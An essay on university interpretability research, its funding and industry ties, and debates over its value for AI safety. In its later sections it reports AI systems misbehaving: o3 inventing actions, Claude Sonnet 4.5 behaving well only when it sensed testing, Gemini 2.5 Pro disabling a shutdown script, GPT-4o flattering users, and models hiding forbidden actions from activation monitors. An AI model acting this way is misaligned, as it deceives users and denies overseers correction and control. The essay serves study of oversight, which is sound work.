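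Most academics therefore studied small models. *NDIF*, a conference poster by researchers at Northeastern University, surveyed 184 recent interpretability studies. It found a 40% gap between the commonly studied models and the best available ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. The mechanism a weak model uses for arithmetic may not exist in a strong one.

### One copy for many laboratories

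The poster describes the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which David Bau directs. Many laboratories send their experiments to one shared copy of a large model, so none has to run its own. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern to build NDIF, partly on DeltaAI, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois. Jonathan Bell, one of the project's leaders, promised in Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* that anyone used to open-source neural network tools could study the largest open language models from a laptop.

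Researchers write the experiments with NNsight, a free software package. In one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' examples, the model is Llama-3-8B and the prompt is "The truth is the". A remote experiment goes like this:

1. The researcher writes a few lines of code that run the prompt, set three neurons in layer 16 to the value 5, and save the output.
2. NNsight does not run these lines immediately. It turns them into a graph of operations, which records where in the model each one belongs.
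3. If the researcher has added the setting `remote=True`, NNsight sends the graph to an NDIF server that already has the model in memory.
4. The server runs the prompt through the model and carries out each operation when the calculation reaches the right layer.
5. It sends back only the values that the researcher chose to save.

With those three neurons turned up, the model finishes the sentence with "lie". In another example, the code copies the activations for "Colosseum" into a prompt about the Louvre, and the model puts the Louvre in Rome. The same code runs on a researcher's own machine without the remote setting, so researchers can find mistakes on a small model before using a large one.

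Researchers can use only the models that NDIF's staff choose to load. These have included Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model when it came out in 2024. NDIF can't offer a model whose owner keeps the parameters secret unless the owner agrees to run NDIF's software on its own computers.

In March 2025, Bau sent the US government a request titled *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025), written with Tom McGrath of the company Goodfire, Sarah Schwettmann of the nonprofit Transluce and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT. They asked for lasting funds for projects like NDIF, computers reserved for interpretability research, and a working group on technical standards at NIST, the national standards agency. Under their proposed standard, outsiders would run experiments inside a company's secure system. The company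 would keep its model's parameters, monitor what the outsiders did and limit how much data they could take away.

Their best argument was about DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had released such models earlier, and Bau and colleagues considered them better, but interpretability researchers were working on R1 because they could inspect its internals. Bau and colleagues also claimed in the request that, with the right tools, "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach". No experiment of the time supported a claim that strong, and they were asking for money for their own field.

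As of late 2026, NDIF's access to computers looks more secure than its staff budget. It uses the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme that gives researchers computing time. NAIRR was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reported that NSF was making it permanent, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists NDIF among the projects NAIRR supports. But computing time does not cover the salaries of the programmers who keep the service running, and the $9 million was a fixed sum. When several of NSF's early AI institutes reached the end of their grants, a spokesperson told FedScoop that further awards were possible "subject to appropriations", meaning that they depended on Congress. NDIF also depends on NSF, though it belongs to a different programme.

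### MAIA and the road to Transluce

Researchers with access to a large model still have to run experiments on it, and a person can examine only so many neurons. Jacob Andreas's group at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) tried to automate this work with another AI system. Tamar Rott Shaham, Schwettmann, Andreas and four others presented the system, called the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent (MAIA), in 2024.

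MAIA is a language model that can also read images and use a set of tools. Given a neuron in a vision network, it can find the photographs that activate the neuron most, generate new pictures from text, edit them, and measure the neuron's response to each. If the top photographs all show dogs on grass, MAIA can generate pictures of a dog on sand and an empty lawn to test whether the neuron responds to the dog or the grass. It repeats this process until it settles on a description of what activates the neuron.

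The team tested each description by generating pictures that should or should not activate the neuron if the description was right, then checking the neuron's responses. MAIA's descriptions predicted the responses better than those of an earlier automatic method, and often about as well as those of human experts. The team also built artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew in advance. MAIA sometimes looked only for evidence that supported its first guess, so people still had to check its work. A good description of what activates a neuron also doesn't show how the rest of the network uses that neuron.

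Schwettmann took this line of work outside the university by founding Transluce with Jacob Steinhardt, who runs an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley. Transluce launched in October 2024 and builds AI tools for examining other AI systems. More than 25 organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have used Docent, its program for searching records of what AI agents did. In an appeal for donations around the end of 2025, Transluce set a target of $11 million for the year and planned to spend about 60% of it on expanding its existing research, including a tenfold increase in computing.

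### A board game and a dinner party

Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas worked together on data visualisation for years, at IBM, at their own studio and at Google, before they set up a laboratory at Harvard. One of its best-known experiments, by Kenneth Li, Bau, Viégas, Wattenberg and two others in 2022, used the board game Othello. The team trained a small language model on lists of legal moves, without giving it the board or the rules. The model learned to predict legal moves almost without error, which it could have done either by memorising which moves tend to follow which or by keeping track of the board.

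Probing suggested that the model represented the board. A small neural network trained on the model's activations misread the state of a square only 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% when trained on activations from a network with random weights. Linear probes did much worse. Because a flexible probe can learn to work out the board itself, the team also changed the activations until the probe read a different position. The model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal in the new position, even when no real game could reach it.

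In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Wattenberg found that a linear probe could read the board state from the Othello network after all. The first team had labelled each disc black or white, but the network recorded whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. Researchers can miss a simple representation when their labels don't match the way the network encodes the information. Othello is also a very favourable case, since the board has only 64 squares and the correct answer is always known.

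The other project began when Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event, as she recalls in *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025). It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it switched to feminine forms. She and Wattenberg wondered whether the model internally represented the user's gender, and what else it might be inferring about the user.

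Their group built TalkTuner, a dashboard for an open-weight Llama model. Probes read the user's apparent age, gender, income and other attributes from the model's activations, and the dashboard displays the results next to the conversation, updating them as the user types. The user can also move a slider to alter the activations, which often changes the answer. These changes are better evidence than the display alone because they show that the model uses these representations.

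The group tested the dashboard with 19 students. Seven mentioned greater transparency, while others felt watched. At a workshop in 2025, researchers worried that some of the probes might reflect stereotypes more than anything the model had inferred. That is a fair objection to any probe trained on invented conversations. A company could also use the readings to work out how much a customer is willing to pay.

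### What does a language model understand?

Ellie Pavlick, at Brown, studies how far language models represent concepts and meaning as people do, and what they lack if they learn only from text. In a 2023 study, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Pavlick looked at how models recall capital cities. In the middle layers, the activations corresponded to the country, such as Poland, and a feed-forward layer then added a vector that changed this to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in a prompt about another country tended to produce that country's capital. So the model had something like a reusable function for "capital of", although this doesn't show whether it understands what a capital is.

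Pavlick has worked as a research scientist at Google DeepMind while holding her professorship. She also leads ARIA, an institute for AI assistants that people can trust, with mental health as its main test case. Brown University announced the institute in July 2025, with $20 million from NSF and $1 million from the bank Capital One. The money covers five years and researchers at about ten institutions. Google is among the collaborators. Interpretability is one of several themes, along with adapting to different users and involving patients in the design, according to Brown University (2025).

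The first announcement said without qualification that language models, unlike humans, have no mental model of the world. That is hard to reconcile with the Othello network, which had a model of a very small world. How far this finding extends to modeling a distressed person's mind is a much harder question, and closer to the one ARIA has to answer.

### Asking which training examples mattered

Some groups study training-data attribution, which means estimating how much individual training examples contributed to a model's output. The obvious method is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the results, but this is impractical for a model that costs millions to train.

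Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto and a large team at Anthropic used an approximation from statistics, the influence function, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). It estimates what would happen if one training example $z$ counted slightly more:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the trained parameters, $L(z,\theta)$ is the model's error on $z$, and $f$ is the log-probability of the answer. The last factor describes how the example $z$ would change the parameters. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training error, describes how strongly the rest of the data limits that change. The first factor converts the change in the parameters into a change in $f$. A positive result means that more weight on $z$ would make the answer more likely.

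$H$ is hard to work with because it has a row and a column for every parameter. For the largest model the team tested, with 52 billion parameters, it would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. The team replaced $H$ with a much smaller approximation that ignores the connections between layers.

In small models, the most influential passages often shared words with the question. In the largest, they were more often related in theme, and sometimes in another language. Strangely, a passage's influence fell to almost nothing if it mentioned the same two things as the prompt and the answer but in the reverse order. Nobody can retrain a model of that size thousands of times to check the estimates, so they are best treated as leads to follow up. An outsider could not have done the study, because it requires the training data as well as the parameters, and most open-weight models are released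 without their data.

Aleksander Madry's group at MIT took the expensive route, on small models. In *Datamodels* (2022), Andrew Ilyas, Madry and colleagues trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers, each on a random part of the same training set. For each test picture, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts the output from the list of training pictures used:

$$\hat y(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

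$S$ is the set of training pictures, $b$ is a constant, and $w_i$ is the estimated contribution of picture $i$. The method works like LIME but removes training examples instead of words. It avoids LIME's worst problem because a network trained on half the pictures is still an ordinary network. The formula predicted the outputs of newly trained networks well, and large weights revealed test pictures that were near-copies of training pictures. A later method from the same group, TRAK, needs far fewer trained models. Madry took leave from MIT in 2023 to join OpenAI, where he first led the team that assessed catastrophic risks.

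### Grants against venture capital

Goodfire, McGrath's company, sells interpretability tools and research to businesses. It raised $50 million in 2025, less than a year after its founding, and Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* lists Anthropic among the investors. According to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026), the company raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The two rounds total about 22 times the NDIF grant. The second alone is larger than the $100 million that NSF and its partners announced in July 2025 for five AI institutes, including ARIA.

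Goodfire's price rose again in November 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken with Goodfire several times while his staff were trying to understand why their AI had caused security breaches. Altman took a particular interest in Nick Cammarata, whose essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is unusually hopeful about reading individual neurons.

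Foundations cover part of the gap for universities. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has invited interpretability proposals. Eric Schmidt also invested in Goodfire's second funding round, so this money is not entirely separate from the industry's.

It is now normal for the heads of these groups to have company ties of some kind. Universities can be slow to update their pages when someone moves, so the table gives a year for ties that may have changed since.

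| Head | University post | Company or nonprofit tie |
|---|---|---|
| David Bau | Northeastern, assistant professor and director of NDIF (2025) | Wrote the 2025 request with founders of Goodfire and Transluce |
| Jacob Andreas | MIT, group head | Developed MAIA with Schwettmann, later of Transluce |
| Sarah Schwettmann | MIT, research scientist | Transluce, co-founder and chief scientist |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Berkeley, assistant professor | Transluce, co-founder and chief executive |
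| Martin Wattenberg | Harvard, professor | Google DeepMind, part-time |
| Fernanda Viégas | Harvard, co-head of the laboratory | Co-founded Google's PAIR research group |
| Ellie Pavlick | Brown, associate professor and head of ARIA | Google DeepMind, research scientist (2025) |
| Roger Grosse | Toronto, professor | Anthropic, influence functions (2023) |
| Aleksander Madry | MIT, professor, on leave from 2023 | OpenAI (from 2023) |

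The source for Steinhardt's and Schwettmann's posts is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and the source for Wattenberg's is Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Google has also employed Tal Linzen, Mor Geva and Victor Veitch while they held professorships.

### What the companies get

The most visible loss to universities is probably people. Kevin Meng, ROME's first author, went to Transluce, and Samuel Marks, who worked on NNsight with Bau, went to Anthropic. Goodfire advertises that its team includes "professors on leave". These are individual cases, and students have always left for industry. But professors on leave take on fewer doctoral students, which could reduce the number of new researchers.

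The effect on independence is harder to judge, and Transluce has published more about it than most. It disclosed in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees' personal holdings and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. No AI developer paid it directly, and it had carried out no paid evaluations. But more than a third of its revenue came from people with a personal stake in companies it might have to criticise.

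In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Transluce and Goodfire were among four organisations that would examine its safety work from inside the company. Founders of both had signed Bau's request for access the year before. Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can use a handful of models for six weeks, at least one of them internal, and read their unedited reasoning and OpenAI's own test results. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for the work. It also approves the staff, can ask for confidential details to be cut from the report, and forbids any publication about models it uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report.

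Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Six weeks with an internal model would still be a lot for a university group that has no access.

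Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, criticizes AI evaluators as a group because they share donors and board members and have close links to the industry. A board member of METR, another of the four assessors, used to advise Transluce. Shared donors are a reason to check the evaluators' work, but they don't show that anybody has changed a finding to please a donor. Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model and published its finding that the model persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users. An equally unwelcome report about an Anthropic model would be a better test of its independence, given who Transluce's donors are.

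## What the heads say about making AI safe, 2023 to 2026

Transluce and other outside evaluators can show that a model misbehaves, but the heads of university groups disagree about whether interpretability can do much more than that to make AI safe. They agree more easily about which problems are still unsolved. David Bau, Martin Wattenberg, Mor Geva and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire.

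### Proving that a system is safe

Tegmark has made the boldest proposal. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), he and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto argued that people can be sure of controlling an AI smarter than themselves only with a mathematical proof that it will behave safely. A very capable AI might deceive its supervisors or learn to pass their tests, but it can't prove a false theorem. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one, and a checker for one standard proof language takes only 300 lines of Python.

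Tegmark and Omohundro considered language models much too messy for such proofs, so the systems that people finally put to use would mostly not be neural networks. The proposal goes roughly like this:

1. A neural network learns a task from examples.
2. People, with help from AI, write a specification, which states exactly what the finished system must and must not do.
3. Another AI studies the trained network's internals and rewrites what it has learned as ordinary code.
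4. An AI finds a proof that the code meets the specification, and a checker that no AI wrote confirms it.
5. Computer chips, laboratory machines and weapons refuse to run any code that arrives without a valid proof.

Step 3 relies on interpretability. Rudin had also wanted to replace black boxes, but with simple models trained directly on the data. Here a black-box network learns first, because a program can improve a network's weights a little at a time but can't improve another program's text that way. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that, after training, ordinary code would do the job as well as the network.

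Tegmark's group has tried step 3 on a very small scale. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that turns small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time, into Python code. One task was to add two binary numbers. MIPS first searched for the smallest network that could do this perfectly. The team then looked at 10,000 examples of the activations that the network carried from one digit to the next, and found that they fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters are enough to store two bits, and these turned out to be the digit to write down and the carry. MIPS tabulated how the bits changed with each input and looked for the shortest formulas that fitted the table:

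$$y = c \oplus s \oplus t \qquad\qquad c_{\text{next}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c+s+t > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are the two digits, $c$ is the carry, $y$ is the digit of the answer, and $\oplus$ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is ordinary column addition in base two. The team then proved that the program adds any binary numbers correctly, though the proof took manual work.

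When a network stores whole numbers instead of bits, MIPS checks whether the activations differ by multiples of a fixed amount. Activations of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they probably represent 1, 2, 4 and 5, each multiplied by 1.5 with 0.2 added.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. That is a good result for a first attempt, but the team had already excluded every task that the networks failed to learn perfectly, so all 30 failures happened in translating networks into programs. MIPS could not extract addition in any base from three to seven. It also failed to extract a program for finding the most common digit in a list, because the network tracked the answer with a continuous quantity and MIPS was built for whole numbers. The largest of these networks carried 81 numbers from step to step.

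Size may not be the only obstacle to translating language models into programs. Belinkov's group found that language models do subtraction with a large number of crude rules. A faithful translation of those rules would be a very long program that sometimes gets the answer wrong. A programmer could write a clean subtraction routine, but it would not describe what the network had learned. Nobody knows how to write a clean program for holding a conversation.

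Tegmark and Omohundro also considered the possibility of a language model writing the code directly, without anyone studying the model's internals. They worried that only an AI already capable enough to be dangerous could put everything it knows into code. For many ordinary programs, though, this approach now looks easier, which reduces the need for interpretability.

### Proofs about the physical world

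AI has become very good at finding proofs since 2023, as Tegmark and Omohundro predicted, so step 4 now looks much easier. Writing the specification is harder. They suggested starting with narrow requirements, such as preventing anyone from getting into a computer without valid credentials, and the proposal is convincing for requirements like these. But they also wanted DNA synthesis machines to refuse any job without a proof of safety. To state that requirement formally, someone would need a mathematical description of what a new molecule does in a human body.

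A proof also covers only the model of the world it starts from. Years before the proposal, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes this objection. Goertzel also doubted that anyone could produce such a proof for an AI small enough to build. Tegmark and Omohundro accept part of the problem. They say that a computation can only approximate a physical machine, and they list limiting the error among their unsolved challenges.

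They nevertheless argued that proof is probably the only way to avoid disaster. They reasoned that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of its safety exists, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a malicious superintelligence may find it. This is reasonable as a claim about a mathematical model of a computer, but a system can be safe even if the proof is too long for anyone to find. The model may also leave out some threats, such as an intruder who bribes an engineer.

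### Control through understanding

Bau Lab's *Creating Resilience in AI* assumes that AI will keep surprising people, and calls for the ability to adapt when it does. This requires the science to find out why a system went wrong, the techniques to fix it, and what the lab calls a culture of power over AI, in which people have the right and the responsibility to control AI and expect to do so.

One objection is that engineers often fix things they don't understand. A company can retrain a model that gives bad answers without knowing which neurons produced them. Understanding can also be less useful than it looks. Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact to a layer hardly helped in choosing where to edit it. Control of a model goes first to whoever holds its weights, however well outsiders understand it, which is a good reason for Bau's 2025 request that the US government support outside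 access.

### Potts looks for a success story

Christopher Potts, whose group at Stanford helped develop causal abstraction, strongly supports interpretability and is blunt about its record on safety. He wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic were organising on the field's next five years.

Most of the essay defends the field. Potts argues that neural networks are not too complex to understand, because they are closed, deterministic systems that humans built. He thinks they should be easier to understand than living cells, which biologists have not given up on. This is only partly right, since humans designed the training process but that process determined the weights. Still, researchers can read every activation and repeat an experiment exactly, which biologists generally can't do with living cells. Potts also argues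 that interpretability has led to improvements, and his example is induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. Their discovery led to better designs for a competing type of language model.

Potts thinks the sceptics have a point about safety. Interpretability may help in the long run, he writes, but "it has not really come close to achieving this goal yet". He credits most of the gains so far to testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing software well. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began to flatter its users extremely in 2025. OpenAI noticed this from the model's behaviour, looked for causes without any special method, and changed the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to a circuit or to particular activations.

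Potts's essay is somewhat inconsistent about what counts as interpretability. He includes informal, improvised analysis of networks when he lists the field's successes, but not when he discusses GPT-4o. By the wider definition, GPT-4o might be a small success. His point holds for the narrower definition, which covers most of the work these groups publish.

GPT-4o was also an easy case for behavioural testing, because anyone could see the flattery in its replies. Potts recognises that other cases will be harder. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would have large, varied teams of people and AI systems try to make it misbehave, and he would rely on them for now. He would also invest in studying activations, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually. He advises the field to develop deeper theory, achieve more practical successes and "diversify away from AI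 safety".

### Usefulness and curiosity

Within months, Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided a case that Potts might have wanted. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at noticing when it was being tested, and it behaved well when it noticed. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

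The behavioural tests alone had given the wrong answer, and an intervention on the model's internals corrected it. This is evidence against the view that interpretability contributes nothing to safety, although the intervention did not repair the model. Because the subtraction changed the model and only partly removed the awareness, the 8% is a better guide to the tests' failure than to how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

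Google DeepMind's interpretability team used this as its main example when it announced a change of direction on 1 December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) said they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI, try the simplest methods first, and measure progress on a "proxy task", a concrete test that stands in for the real problem. Researchers could still explore out of curiosity, but should check after a couple of weeks whether the work was leading to anything useful.

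The team had learned this partly from its own mistakes. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations. The accuracy kept improving, but nobody knew how high it had to be. When the team moved to practical tests, it predicted that probes built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, but the prediction was mostly wrong. The autoencoders were still useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for.

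In another case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which required no access to activations, and it suggested that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they told the model that shutdown took priority over its other task, it always complied.

University groups have reason to be uneasy about this programme. Nanda and colleagues hold work on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, because the results may be quirks that don't carry over to the best systems. Much of the field's research uses such models, including the work on the Othello network, which Nanda himself had studied, and on Tegmark's binary adder. But simple methods need less computing power, which helps researchers outside the companies. The team credited others,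 including the university researchers Potts and Jacob Steinhardt, with having made some of these points earlier, and thanked Bau and Wattenberg for comments on a draft.

Bau answered publicly a few days later, at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) compared the field to the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, who around 1600 were turning fine glass into spectacles, a very useful product. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to build a better telescope, and the Venetian senate doubled his salary because the telescope could spot ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. He then pointed it at the sky out of curiosity and found the moons of Jupiter.

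In the talk, Bau divides the lab's work by purpose. Some of it aims at a lie detector, which would reveal when a model's output differs from what it represents internally. He considers "empowerment" the most important purpose, by which he means keeping people able to understand the world when AI does much of the thinking, for instance by teaching them things that an AI has discovered and no human knew. The Harvard dashboard, which shows users what a model has inferred about them, is a modest step toward this. The third purpose, which he gave the talk to defend, is science. He argues that AI is the first non-human example of rational thought that people can take apart, so they should use it to study what thinking is.

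The story of Galileo shows that curiosity can lead to great discoveries, but not how often it does, because people rarely tell stories about searches that found nothing. A reader also objected that Galileo was not just idly curious, since he hoped to learn something about the major astronomical dispute of his day. Bau agreed and edited the essay. In the revised version, Galileo seems a little more like the researchers Nanda's team wanted, who follow their curiosity but know what question it might settle.

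The two sides were closer than the titles suggest. Both praised an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which one group trained a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers tried to discover it. Nanda and colleagues agreed that part of the field should do open-ended science, but thought too many people were already doing it. They also expected very capable AI fairly soon, which makes research with distant benefits less attractive. Bau thought the questions were worth asking even if the answers had no practical use. That is a good case for university research, but he gave no argument that curiosity would make AI safe in time.

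### Are the neurons readable after all?

Nanda's team had given up on complete understanding because it still seemed far out of reach. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged that pessimism on 15 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). For years many researchers had believed in superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. The standard example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If such mixtures are arbitrary, nobody can read the neurons directly, and researchers must first separate the concepts with something like a sparse autoencoder.

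Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence but now thinks he and others misread it. When he retrained the old image network at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary design improvements, nearly every neuron in its last layer became easy to interpret. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% have two related ones, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated jobs can be explained by how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

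According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis, and warned that some readers had taken it too far.

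The figures of 90% and 0.01% probably measure different things, so they may not conflict. A neuron's label describes what makes it respond, but explaining an answer also requires knowing how thousands of neurons combine to produce it. The 90% also depends on what counts as one job and whether to include weak responses, as Cammarata says. If he is right, researchers can spend less effort on separating concepts and more on tracing how they interact. That would be a gain, but a network of readable neurons could still do something dangerous that nobody had noticed.

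### Monitors that read activations

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction a few weeks later. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritizes work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

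One reason is that models' written reasoning, which was enough to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown, is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. When that happens, investigators need to find out what the model was "thinking" at the time, and its own account may not be enough.

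Lindsey says the team has put a lot of work into such investigations and considers it more urgent than before to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Potts had expected behavioural tests to eventually need this kind of support, and Anthropic is now preparing for that. His August 2025 verdict also needs some revision, because interpretability has since corrected a misleading safety test and become part of how Anthropic investigates real incidents. These uses detect and diagnose bad behaviour, but they don't provide the guarantee Tegmark wanted. A monitor that misses things is also most likely to be trusted when the model's written reasoning looks harmless.
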